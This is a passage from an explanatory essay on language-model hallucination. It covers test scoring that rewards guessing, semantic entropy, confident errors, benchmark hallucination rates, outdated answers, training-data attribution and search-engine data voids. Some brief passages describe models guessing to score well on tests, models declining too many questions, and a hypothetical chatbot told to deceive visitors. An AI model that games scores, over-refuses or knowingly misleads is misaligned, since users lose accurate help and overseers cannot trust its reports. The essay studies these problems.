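The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the exam. In the first, the model gives some error a probability above 1/|E|, so the rule wrongly marks it valid. The model then writes that error more than twice as often as it appears on the exam, where its share is 1/(2|E|). In the second, the model gives many valid texts too little probability, so the rule wrongly marks them as errors. If the model is calibrated, its total probability for everything below the threshold still roughly matches how common those texts are in the training source. The valid texts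 can't account for much of that total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are relatively few of them, so the rest must belong to errors. A calibrated model that can't tell valid birthdays from invalid ones will therefore write some invalid ones.

How often this happens depends on how many facts the model has seen only once. Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, then the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts some small corrections from this floor:

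error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts seen once, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20%, each person has 364 wrong dates, and there are 100 million examples, the corrections total about two percentage points, so the lower bound for a perfectly calibrated model is 18%.

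The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, with a single right answer and a single way to write it. Errors in real training data would probably cause more hallucinations. The result doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But models have often invented references, even though real publications are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of publications.

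A finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never do so. By their theorem, a language model that avoids errors has to give up calibration in this sense, and further training does tend to make calibration worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

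Calibration scores are a poor substitute for counting false statements. Kalai and colleagues show this with a model that always states 0% confidence, which has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong and the largest possible calibration error if they are all right.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers' further training is meant to remove many of these errors, but chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, as it does on an exam with no penalty for mistakes.

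"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations.

Results from two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi also used, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and left 2.6% unanswered, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% and left 63.2% unanswered. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first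 test therefore came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from human exams. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, and the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.

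With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 points per 100 questions in the first set of SimpleQA results, and o4-mini scores about −56. This reverses their ranking, although both would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Penalties for wrong answers are common in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that developers should apply this to the well-known benchmarks instead of creating more specialised ones. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated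 the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score.

In the same experiment, these models adjusted poorly to the stakes. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, which means they kept answering questions they should have skipped.

This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing. The claim that the tests are a main reason models guess is plausible but less certain. Kalai and colleagues infer it from the fact that developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores. They didn't train one model under each grading scheme and compare the results.

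Liu and colleagues object that abstention doesn't fix what the model got wrong. In their example, a program operates a website for its user, but its internal representation of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it may report that it isn't sure how to finish, which avoids a false claim but leaves the form unsent. Similarly, a chatbot that reports that it is unsure of the museum's Monday hours spares the traveller a false answer, but the traveller still doesn't know when to go.

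Abstaining doesn't teach a model anything, so a falling hallucination rate can hide a lack of progress in knowledge. This isn't much of an argument against penalties for wrong answers, since Kalai and colleagues don't suggest that abstaining adds knowledge. Models can also abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer 49.67% of the questions and GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93%. The paper suggests that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

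### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

A model can only abstain at the right moments if something separates its guesses from its sound answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used agreement for this purpose. Their software asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The software then measures how widely the answers are scattered. In the simplest version, if pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

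H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

One of the paper's examples is a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call answers like G12D "confabulations", meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random number the software starts from.

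This is much narrower than NIST's use of the word. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors learned from misconceptions in the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward. The narrow sense is still in use. For example, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers as one form of hallucination.

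The researchers tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. It scored 0.790 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version based only on the probabilities of the exact words, without regard to meaning, scored 0.691. The improvement shows that much of the apparent uncertainty in a model's answers is about phrasing.

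A score of 0.790 still leaves plenty of mistakes, some of which come from how the software groups answers by meaning. For example, a model was asked several times when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one attempt and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer. Most of the tests also used models that are now several generations old, such as Llama 2.

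A larger limitation follows from the definition of semantic entropy, which is 0 whenever all the answers have the same meaning, even if they are wrong. If a model learned the Wexcombe museum's Monday hours from an outdated travel page, it may repeat them in all ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with errors like this.

### High certainty and a wrong answer

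An outdated answer is easy to explain because the model never learned the current fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a stranger kind of error, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can answer the same question correctly.

The researchers asked each model trivia questions several times and kept those it answered correctly every time. They say the model "knows" these answers. They then asked the same questions in two other settings. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The models now got some of the answers wrong. For each wrong answer, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first piece, the gap between that probability and that of the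 next most likely piece, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain. Training models to follow instructions made their wrong answers more certain. In the child setting, about 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of 0.9 or higher. High-certainty errors also recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. For one Llama model, the high-certainty errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors.

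The high-certainty errors in the Alice and Bob setting might be correct predictions of how a mediocre student would answer, rather than failures to use what the model has learned. That setting describes Alice as the smarter student, has Bob answer the questions, and mentions that Bob only needs to pass. But the high-certainty errors also appeared in the child setting, which has no such character.

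All the models in the study were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers picked settings that tend to cause errors, so the percentages don't estimate how often today's chatbots do this. But the study shows that some false answers are confident in every sense of the word, so software that withholds low-certainty answers will let them through.

### What the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures

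Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted hallucination rate that depends on whether a model answers or abstains. Its benchmark asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

This formula excludes the questions that the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not what share of all its answers are wrong.

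The company also reports a Net Score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls it the Omniscience Index. It matches the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. Here are three invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 | 90 |
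| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Hallucination rate | 40/50 = 80% | 10/50 = 20% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Net Score | 10 | 40 | 82 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but A has four times B's hallucination rate because it guesses where B abstains. Model C has the same hallucination rate as A because it usually guesses when it can't answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers than B because this seldom happens.

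Real models show the same pattern. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of all questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. Artificial Analysis' formula would give hallucination rates of about 49% and 96% for the same results, so readers need to know what each benchmark divides by before comparing their rates.

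Professional writers also misread the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't be shares of the same total, since they add up to 142%. They are consistent under the company's definition, which divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model missed 46% of the questions, and 88% of 46% is about 40.5%. Subtracting that from 54% gives about 13.5, close to the Net Score of 13 that the article reports.

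When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. According to The Decoder, the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5.1 at its high setting and 64% for Grok 4. Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, but that when it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten rather than declining to answer.

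By late 2026 the lowest rates were far below that: Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. It updated the benchmark in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. But models answered most of those questions correctly, and the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the update probably explains little of the fall from 88% to 4% between two generations of Google's models. The fall looks much more like a change in how readily the models abstain. That fits the idea that developers respond to scoring, though the figures can't show why Google's models changed.

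A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next on the list at 8%.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy (79%) and the best Net Score (67). These scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers at most about 4% of the questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Fable 5.2 therefore gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

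### How sure readers become

A person using a chatbot normally sees only the wording of one answer, not the probabilities or the other nine answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to their answers with how confident readers became in those answers, and called the difference the "calibration gap". In an invented example from the paper, a model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 95%.

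In the study, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 301 participants in the United States read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's certainty by the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

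"There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025). When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, a difference the researchers call the "discrimination gap". Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

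The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model certainty, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People probably overestimate a chatbot's accuracy less on everyday questions, which it answers correctly more often. Most participants also lacked the expertise to judge answers to the academic questions, so they had little besides the explanation to rely on.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths that opened with low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's probability, so that a low-probability answer opened with doubt. The tone is then only as informative as the probabilities. A chatbot that used this method would state high-certainty errors, of the kind that Simhi and colleagues found, in its most confident wording.

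## When is a wrong answer an ordinary mistake or an outdated answer?

A chatbot that wrongly tells a traveller the Wexcombe Clock Museum is open on Mondays may have made up the hours, learned them before they changed, or repeated someone else's mistake. Many researchers call all three hallucinations, but others use the word only for made-up answers and have different names for the other two.

### Wrong answers that may not be hallucinations

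An outdated answer was true when the model's training text ended but isn't true any more. Telling it from an ordinary mistake means checking what was true on the cut-off date, which can be unclear. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), some models' answers give a cut-off that is too early and also include made-up events from long after the real one. Several models had more than one partial cut-off, possibly because developers had added newer text at later stages of training.

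A copied misconception was never true, but people have written it down often enough for a model to learn it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* gives "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" as an example of a hallucination, though people were repeating that claim long before language models existed. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, calls such errors "imitative falsehoods" and lists them among the causes of hallucination. An error counts as a copied misconception if the training text states the claim as fact, but not if the text only debunks it.

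When an answer repeats an error from its source, such as a summary that gives the old travel page's Monday hours, a reader who has the source can easily trace the error to it.

A slip in reasoning or arithmetic starts from correct facts but reaches a wrong conclusion, so it can be identified by checking each step separately. A model might correctly write that the museum has 300 clocks in 12 rooms, then calculate an average of 30 per room instead of 25. Although such slips don't involve invented facts, the taxonomy classifies them as hallucinations, under "logical inconsistencies", and cites a figure of 19% for that category's share of all cases.

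When a model misreads a question, its answer is often correct for a different question. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a user asks the model to translate a question into Spanish, and the model answers the question in English. Liu and colleagues, writing about programs that act on a user's behalf, treat ignored instructions as a separate kind of error, because the model's beliefs may be correct.

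A program can also plan badly from correct information. Liu and colleagues describe a payment page with two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". A program that tries to click "Submit" is hallucinating, because the page has no such button. If the program listed both buttons correctly and then clicked "Cancel", that would be a planning error. An error is a hallucination if the program's output states or assumes something false about the page.

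Falsehoods that a model states knowingly are the hardest errors to identify. Suppose a rival attraction runs a chatbot with instructions to tell visitors that the clock museum has shut for good. A tester could ask the same model without those instructions, and if it then gives the right hours, the false answer didn't come from a gap in its training. But a changed answer doesn't prove deceit. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested also answered correctly in one setting and wrongly in another, and nobody had told them to mislead anyone. What Liu and colleagues call incentive errors, in which an uncertain model sounds sure, are a weaker category, because being unsure of a claim isn't the same as knowing it is false.

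### Why researchers disagree about outdated answers

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training text or with its input, meaning the user's question and any documents supplied with it. The paper treats factuality as a separate problem.

Bang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks a model with a September 2023 cut-off when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model gives the dates of the 2021 Tokyo Games. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but they don't consider it a hallucination, since it agrees with what the model learned. In another example, they count a true answer as a hallucination. A document wrongly places the 2024 Games in Cape Town, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris.

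Their reasons are partly practical. A developer can reduce invention by training a model to abstain, whereas correcting outdated facts requires newer information, for instance through retrieval. With a single score for both problems, the developer wouldn't know which one to work on. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction and credits it to a 2024 paper by Augenstein and colleagues.

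Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training text supports it, even a single unreliable web page. By this definition, the claim about the Great Wall isn't a hallucination, and neither are many false medical claims.

The definition is also difficult to apply, since outsiders can't usually search a commercial model's training text. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in because they assume most advanced models have trained on it. For one of their tests, software generates 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, and a language model marks the answers. GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions, and 45% of the answers it gave were hallucinations. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% and hallucinated in 27% of its answers. Some of the answers marked as hallucinations may have agreed with other pages in the training text. Those wouldn't count as hallucinations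 under the definition, but the test can't detect them.

Researchers who take the present world as their standard count outdated answers as hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) refers to "temporally induced hallucinations" and expresses the risk for a fact f as a probability:

τ(f) = P(f is outdated when the user asks | f was true at the training cut-off)

The paper puts τ above 0.5 within months for the fastest-changing subjects, while fixed facts stay valid indefinitely. Small museums' opening days fall in between. If one museum in ten changed its opening days each year, a model with a two-year-old cut-off would be wrong about roughly 19% of them (1 − 0.9²), even if it had learned every old schedule correctly.

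*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* has a category called "temporal disorientation", which includes outdated facts, and cites a figure of 12% for its share of hallucinations. The paper's example of this category is the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won the prize, so the claim is made up rather than outdated. If the people who did the counting used the label as loosely, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how often answers are outdated.

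### The claim that old information is current

Everyone in this dispute agrees on the facts. The sentence "The Wexcombe Clock Museum is open on Mondays" is true if the reference world, in Liu and colleagues' sense, is the world of January 2026, and false if it is the world of December 2026. Researchers can settle most of the dispute by stating the date of the reference world.

But the sentence is in the present tense, so it makes a claim about time as well as about the museum. It can be split into two atomic claims:

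- The museum opened on Mondays in January 2026. This is true, and the training text supports it.
- It still does. This is false, and text that ended in January couldn't have supported it.

On this reading, an outdated answer contains an unsupported claim even by Bang and colleagues' test. Their Olympics example has the same problem, because "latest" means latest as of the day the user asks. Text from before September 2023 also often mentioned that Paris would host the Games in the summer of 2024, so a model with access to the current date could have worked out that Tokyo was no longer the latest host.

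By this reasoning, every present-tense sentence a model writes goes beyond its training text, even "Paris is the capital of France", though hardly any reader needs a date on that sentence. Readers do need one for opening hours, prices and office-holders, and a few extra words can supply it. "As of January 2026, the museum opened on Mondays" stays true even if the museum later changes its hours.

In a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reported by the American newsletter Popular Information, AI assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death, and one answer described a vaccine trial from 2006 as under way. The trial did take place, so only the claim that it was happening now was false.

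When asked about a year beyond its training text, a model sometimes repeats the last fact it learned and sometimes makes up a new one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first error "stale recall" and the second "confabulation". It tested six small models, and Llama-2, which had the earliest cut-off, produced the most of both errors. Llama-2 had 190 cases of stale recall, while the other models had between 18 and 76. Bang and colleagues would call only confabulation a hallucination, though both errors come from a lack of recent text.

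### Tracing errors to the training text

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) investigated where false statements come from. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. Software split the responses into claims and checked each against a source suited to the task, such as the official index of Python packages for code.

Their definition of a hallucination is broad. It covers claims that contradict established knowledge, unsupported additions to a summary even if they are true, and wrong answers to questions such as whether 7411 is a prime number. GPT-4's hallucination score was 3% on summaries, 4% on code packages and 13% on biographies, but 86% on a set of yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, flight connections and senators' education. Those questions require a model to calculate or to search through many possibilities,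 so many of the wrong answers were probably reasoning errors. Counting such errors as ordinary mistakes would give a much lower score for the same responses. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't describe current models.

Ravichander and colleagues then took some of the false claims, searched large collections of training text for them, and sorted the errors into three types:

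- Type A: the right fact was in the text, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the text contained the wrong fact, or contained something that became wrong out of context.
- Type C: the text contained neither, and the model made something up.

An error can belong to both A and B. A large collection of web pages may include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place his birth in Kenya.

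The mix of types varied by subject. When a model writes a program that loads a nonexistent package, the package's name often comes from existing text. The researchers found 21 of 29 such names (72%) from Llama-3-70B in the text they searched, and 28 of 73 (38%) from OLMo, an openly documented model. Some of the names belonged to files inside another programmer's project, and some to parts of a real package. Others belonged to packages that developers had since retired, which makes them outdated answers. By Bang and colleagues' definition, some of these may not be hallucinations.

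When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in their training data, which makes these errors Type A. Invented meetings had the least basis in the training data. The researchers asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born, and about many other impossible pairs. They then analysed the replies of three models that often described such meetings. The two names in a pair rarely appeared together in any document, so the models are very unlikely to have copied the meetings.

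Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries from the better models. They found that 83% got something in the article wrong, while 17% added a fact from outside it.

As the researchers acknowledge, these searches are seriously limited because finding a claim in the text doesn't prove that the model learned it there, and a text can imply a fact without stating it in the words of the search. In the package study, only OLMo had a public record of its training text. For Llama and GPT models, the researchers searched public collections of web pages, which may differ a good deal from those models' training text.

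*OLMoTrace* (2025) matches a model's output against trillions of pieces of its training text, which works only if the developer has published that text. Other methods try to estimate how much each document influenced an answer. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), earlier tests made such estimates look easier than they are, because the supporting document often used the same words as the answer and a simple keyword search could find it.

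In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided that uncertainty by training models on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. Tracing was less accurate when several documents repeated a fact or when the collection included distracting documents. Misconceptions and old opening hours tend to appear on many similar pages, so they may be among the hardest errors to trace.

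### Outdated answers and answers that change

A tester can also score outdated answers separately without considering what caused them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

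Full Fact scores chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Factuality includes avoiding hallucination. Timeliness covers whether the information is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. The two overlap, because an outdated figure is also inaccurate, but separate scores show whether a chatbot's errors are mainly made-up or outdated information.

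The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Full Fact points out that these errors have real consequences when the answer concerns people's rights or entitlements. Several chatbots also stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This is much like an outdated answer, because the rule is real but the chatbot has left out where it applies.

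Full Fact found that chatbots clearly answered inconsistently in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, its training cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because the cut-off stays the same unless the company switches to another model. The software may have picked different words at random, or a web search may have found a different page. Full Fact's 22 questions are enough to show that these failures happen, but not how common they are in everyday use.

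Answers can also vary with the language of the question. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* scored 100 answers in German and English from each of 15 AI systems. Of the 1,500 answers, 242 were outdated or wrong, and the trade site found no invented changes. Claude had no outdated or wrong answers and Copilot had 52. When asked in German about the tax on restaurant meals in Germany, ChatGPT gave the current rate of 7%, but in English it gave the old rate of 19%. ChatGPT therefore had access to the new rate, either from its training or through search. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, also reports significant gaps between English and Spanish answers, based on 151,872 answers about the US midterm elections.

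### Six wrong answers about the clock museum

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination most broadly, as any answer outside the set of all acceptable answers to a question. This includes errors of logic and failures to follow instructions. The paper also counts true statements that a model reaches by bad reasoning or without support in its training text, which it calls "procedural hallucination". A model that correctly guessed that the Wexcombe museum closes on Mondays would therefore still be hallucinating.

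The table sorts six wrong answers to the question "Is the Wexcombe Clock Museum open on Mondays?" The traveller asks in December 2026, and the museum stopped opening on Mondays in March. The middle column of verdicts gives the results of Liu and colleagues' formal test, with the present world as the reference.

| How the wrong answer arose | Hallucination for Bang and colleagues? | For Liu and colleagues, judged against the present world? | For Li and colleagues? |
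|---|---|---|---|
| The training text ended in January and gave the hours correctly at that time. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The training text ended in June, and the model repeats travel pages that were already wrong. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user supplies an old travel page, and the model reports its hours accurately. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user supplies the new hours, "Tuesday to Sunday", and the model concludes that Monday is included. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
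| The model correctly states that a clock museum in another town is open on Mondays. | Arguably | No | Yes |
| The training text never mentioned the museum, and the model guesses. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer about the other town is true, so it passes Liu and colleagues' test even though it doesn't help the traveller. Whether Bang and colleagues would count it as a hallucination depends on whether answering about the wrong museum is inconsistent with the question. If the model had given the other museum's hours as Wexcombe's, the claim would be false, and Liu and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

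In four of the six cases, the traveller may read the same sentence, "Yes, the Wexcombe Clock Museum is open on Mondays." The exceptions are the answer that names another town and, if the model shows its reasoning, the one that misreads "Tuesday to Sunday". A link helps only if it leads to the page the model used. A model that has learned the new hours may still repeat the old ones after it fetches an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines this problem.

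The traveller could look for an archived copy of the museum's website. If it lists Monday opening in January, the answer is probably outdated, but the model could also have guessed, since a yes-or-no question has only two answers. A wrong answer can also have several causes. A model may have learned the new hours from the museum's website and the old ones from a dozen travel pages, then repeated the version that appeared more often in its training text. In that case, the answer is outdated and copied from wrong sources, and the model also failed to use a correct fact it had been trained on.

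## How does a search engine that returns links mislead people?

A traveller who relies on an ordinary list of links can also turn up at the Wexcombe Clock Museum on a Monday and find it closed. Google shows words taken from the pages it lists and adds little beyond implying that these pages are more likely to help than the ones it left out. That can be true even if the first page gives the wrong hours.

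### What ranking measures

Google wrote in *How Google Fights Disinformation*, a white paper from February 2019, that its ranking system "does not identify the intent or factual accuracy" of what it ranks. Later that year Danny Sullivan, the company's search liaison, wrote on Twitter that machines can't determine whether content is accurate, as Search Engine Roundtable reported.

The software instead measures signals, which are features of a page that tend to accompany reliability. The best known is the number of good pages that link to the page. Google says in a blog post on quality that it also has more than 10,000 raters, who run sample searches and score the results for expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Their scores help Google judge how well its systems work, but don't directly change any page's ranking. For subjects such as health and finance, the system gives more weight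 to signs of expertise and trustworthiness.

Sites with good reputations probably publish fewer falsehoods, so the method works much of the time. But a reputation covers a whole page or site, and individual sentences on it can still be false. The old travel page may have collected hundreds of links over ten years, and a small museum's website hardly any. The wrong hours could then rank above the right ones even when the system works as Google designed it.

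### How a list of links goes wrong

In late 2016, a top Google result for the question of whether the Holocaust happened was a post denying it from the white supremacist site Stormfront. Google then changed its algorithm, according to Poynter (2017). The post probably ranked high because it closely matched the question. Holocaust deniers write pages about whether it happened, a question historians write about less often than how it happened.

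A good page can also be missing from the results, either because it never entered the index or because it ranks too low. Ranking too low is nearly as bad as not being indexed, because few people look past the first page. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) reports that fewer than 3% of queries on Microsoft's search engine Bing led anyone to the second page of results. Nothing on the screen shows that information is missing, so readers can't notice the omission as easily as they can doubt a false statement.

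Some results are out of date. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people who searched Google for news got earlier stories about New York, a failure that led to the creation of Google News a year later. Extracts can also be out of date, because Google has only the version of a page that Googlebot last downloaded. For some days after the clock museum changed its website, the extract might still have shown it as open on Mondays, though anyone who clicked the link would have seen the new hours.

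Search engine optimisation is the practice of designing a site so that it ranks higher in search results, and most of it is ordinary marketing. Bradshaw (2019), in *Disinformation optimised*, studied how 29 "junk news" sites used it between January 2016 and March 2019, and found that it helped people find the sites through Google more than paid advertising did. Google's changes to its algorithm also had a significant effect on how easily people could find the sites, so ranking is a cause of the problem that the company can address.

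### Data voids

Search results are easiest to manipulate when little other material matches the search. Michael Golebiewski of Bing coined "data void" to describe search terms for which there is little or no relevant material, or only deeply problematic material. A search engine still returns whatever matches these terms.

Golebiewski and danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing both showed counts of tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of weather, property and directory pages that software generates for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place and optimised them a little for search could have reached the top of the results.

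People did something similar with Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, after a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Almost nobody had searched for the town before. Within hours, Twitter and Reddit users had linked its name and the gunman's to "Antifa", a label for left-wing militants, and the association reached the first page of results and the list of suggested searches. Golebiewski and boyd describe a Newsweek headline that blamed Antifa for the murders and ended with "According to Far-Right Media". The results page cut off those words, so searchers saw the claim without its source.

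Coverage of a news event soon fills voids like this one. Voids around obscure phrases last longer and slowly accumulate bad material, according to a project by the Assembly Fellowship (2020). Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he typed "black on white crime" into Google and found a white supremacist group's website first. This is his own account of his motives, but Google did return such results. Golebiewski and boyd point out that hardly anyone outside such groups used the phrase on a website. News coverage of the murders later improved the results, and white nationalists moved to a different phrase.

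Some data voids arise without deliberate manipulation. For example, image searches for "CEO" returned dozens of white men, partly because companies that sell stock photos rarely put that label on anyone else.

Golebiewski and boyd conclude that deleting bad pages doesn't fix a data void, because new ones replace them until someone writes something better. A search engine can at least warn people. In 2022 Google began showing banners above some results. One said "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" and cautioned that some might be unreliable, which is about as close as a list of links comes to declining to answer. Google's *Reliable results on Search* describes the message, but Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids* reports that researchers found Google no longer displays it for low-quality results.

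### Featured snippets

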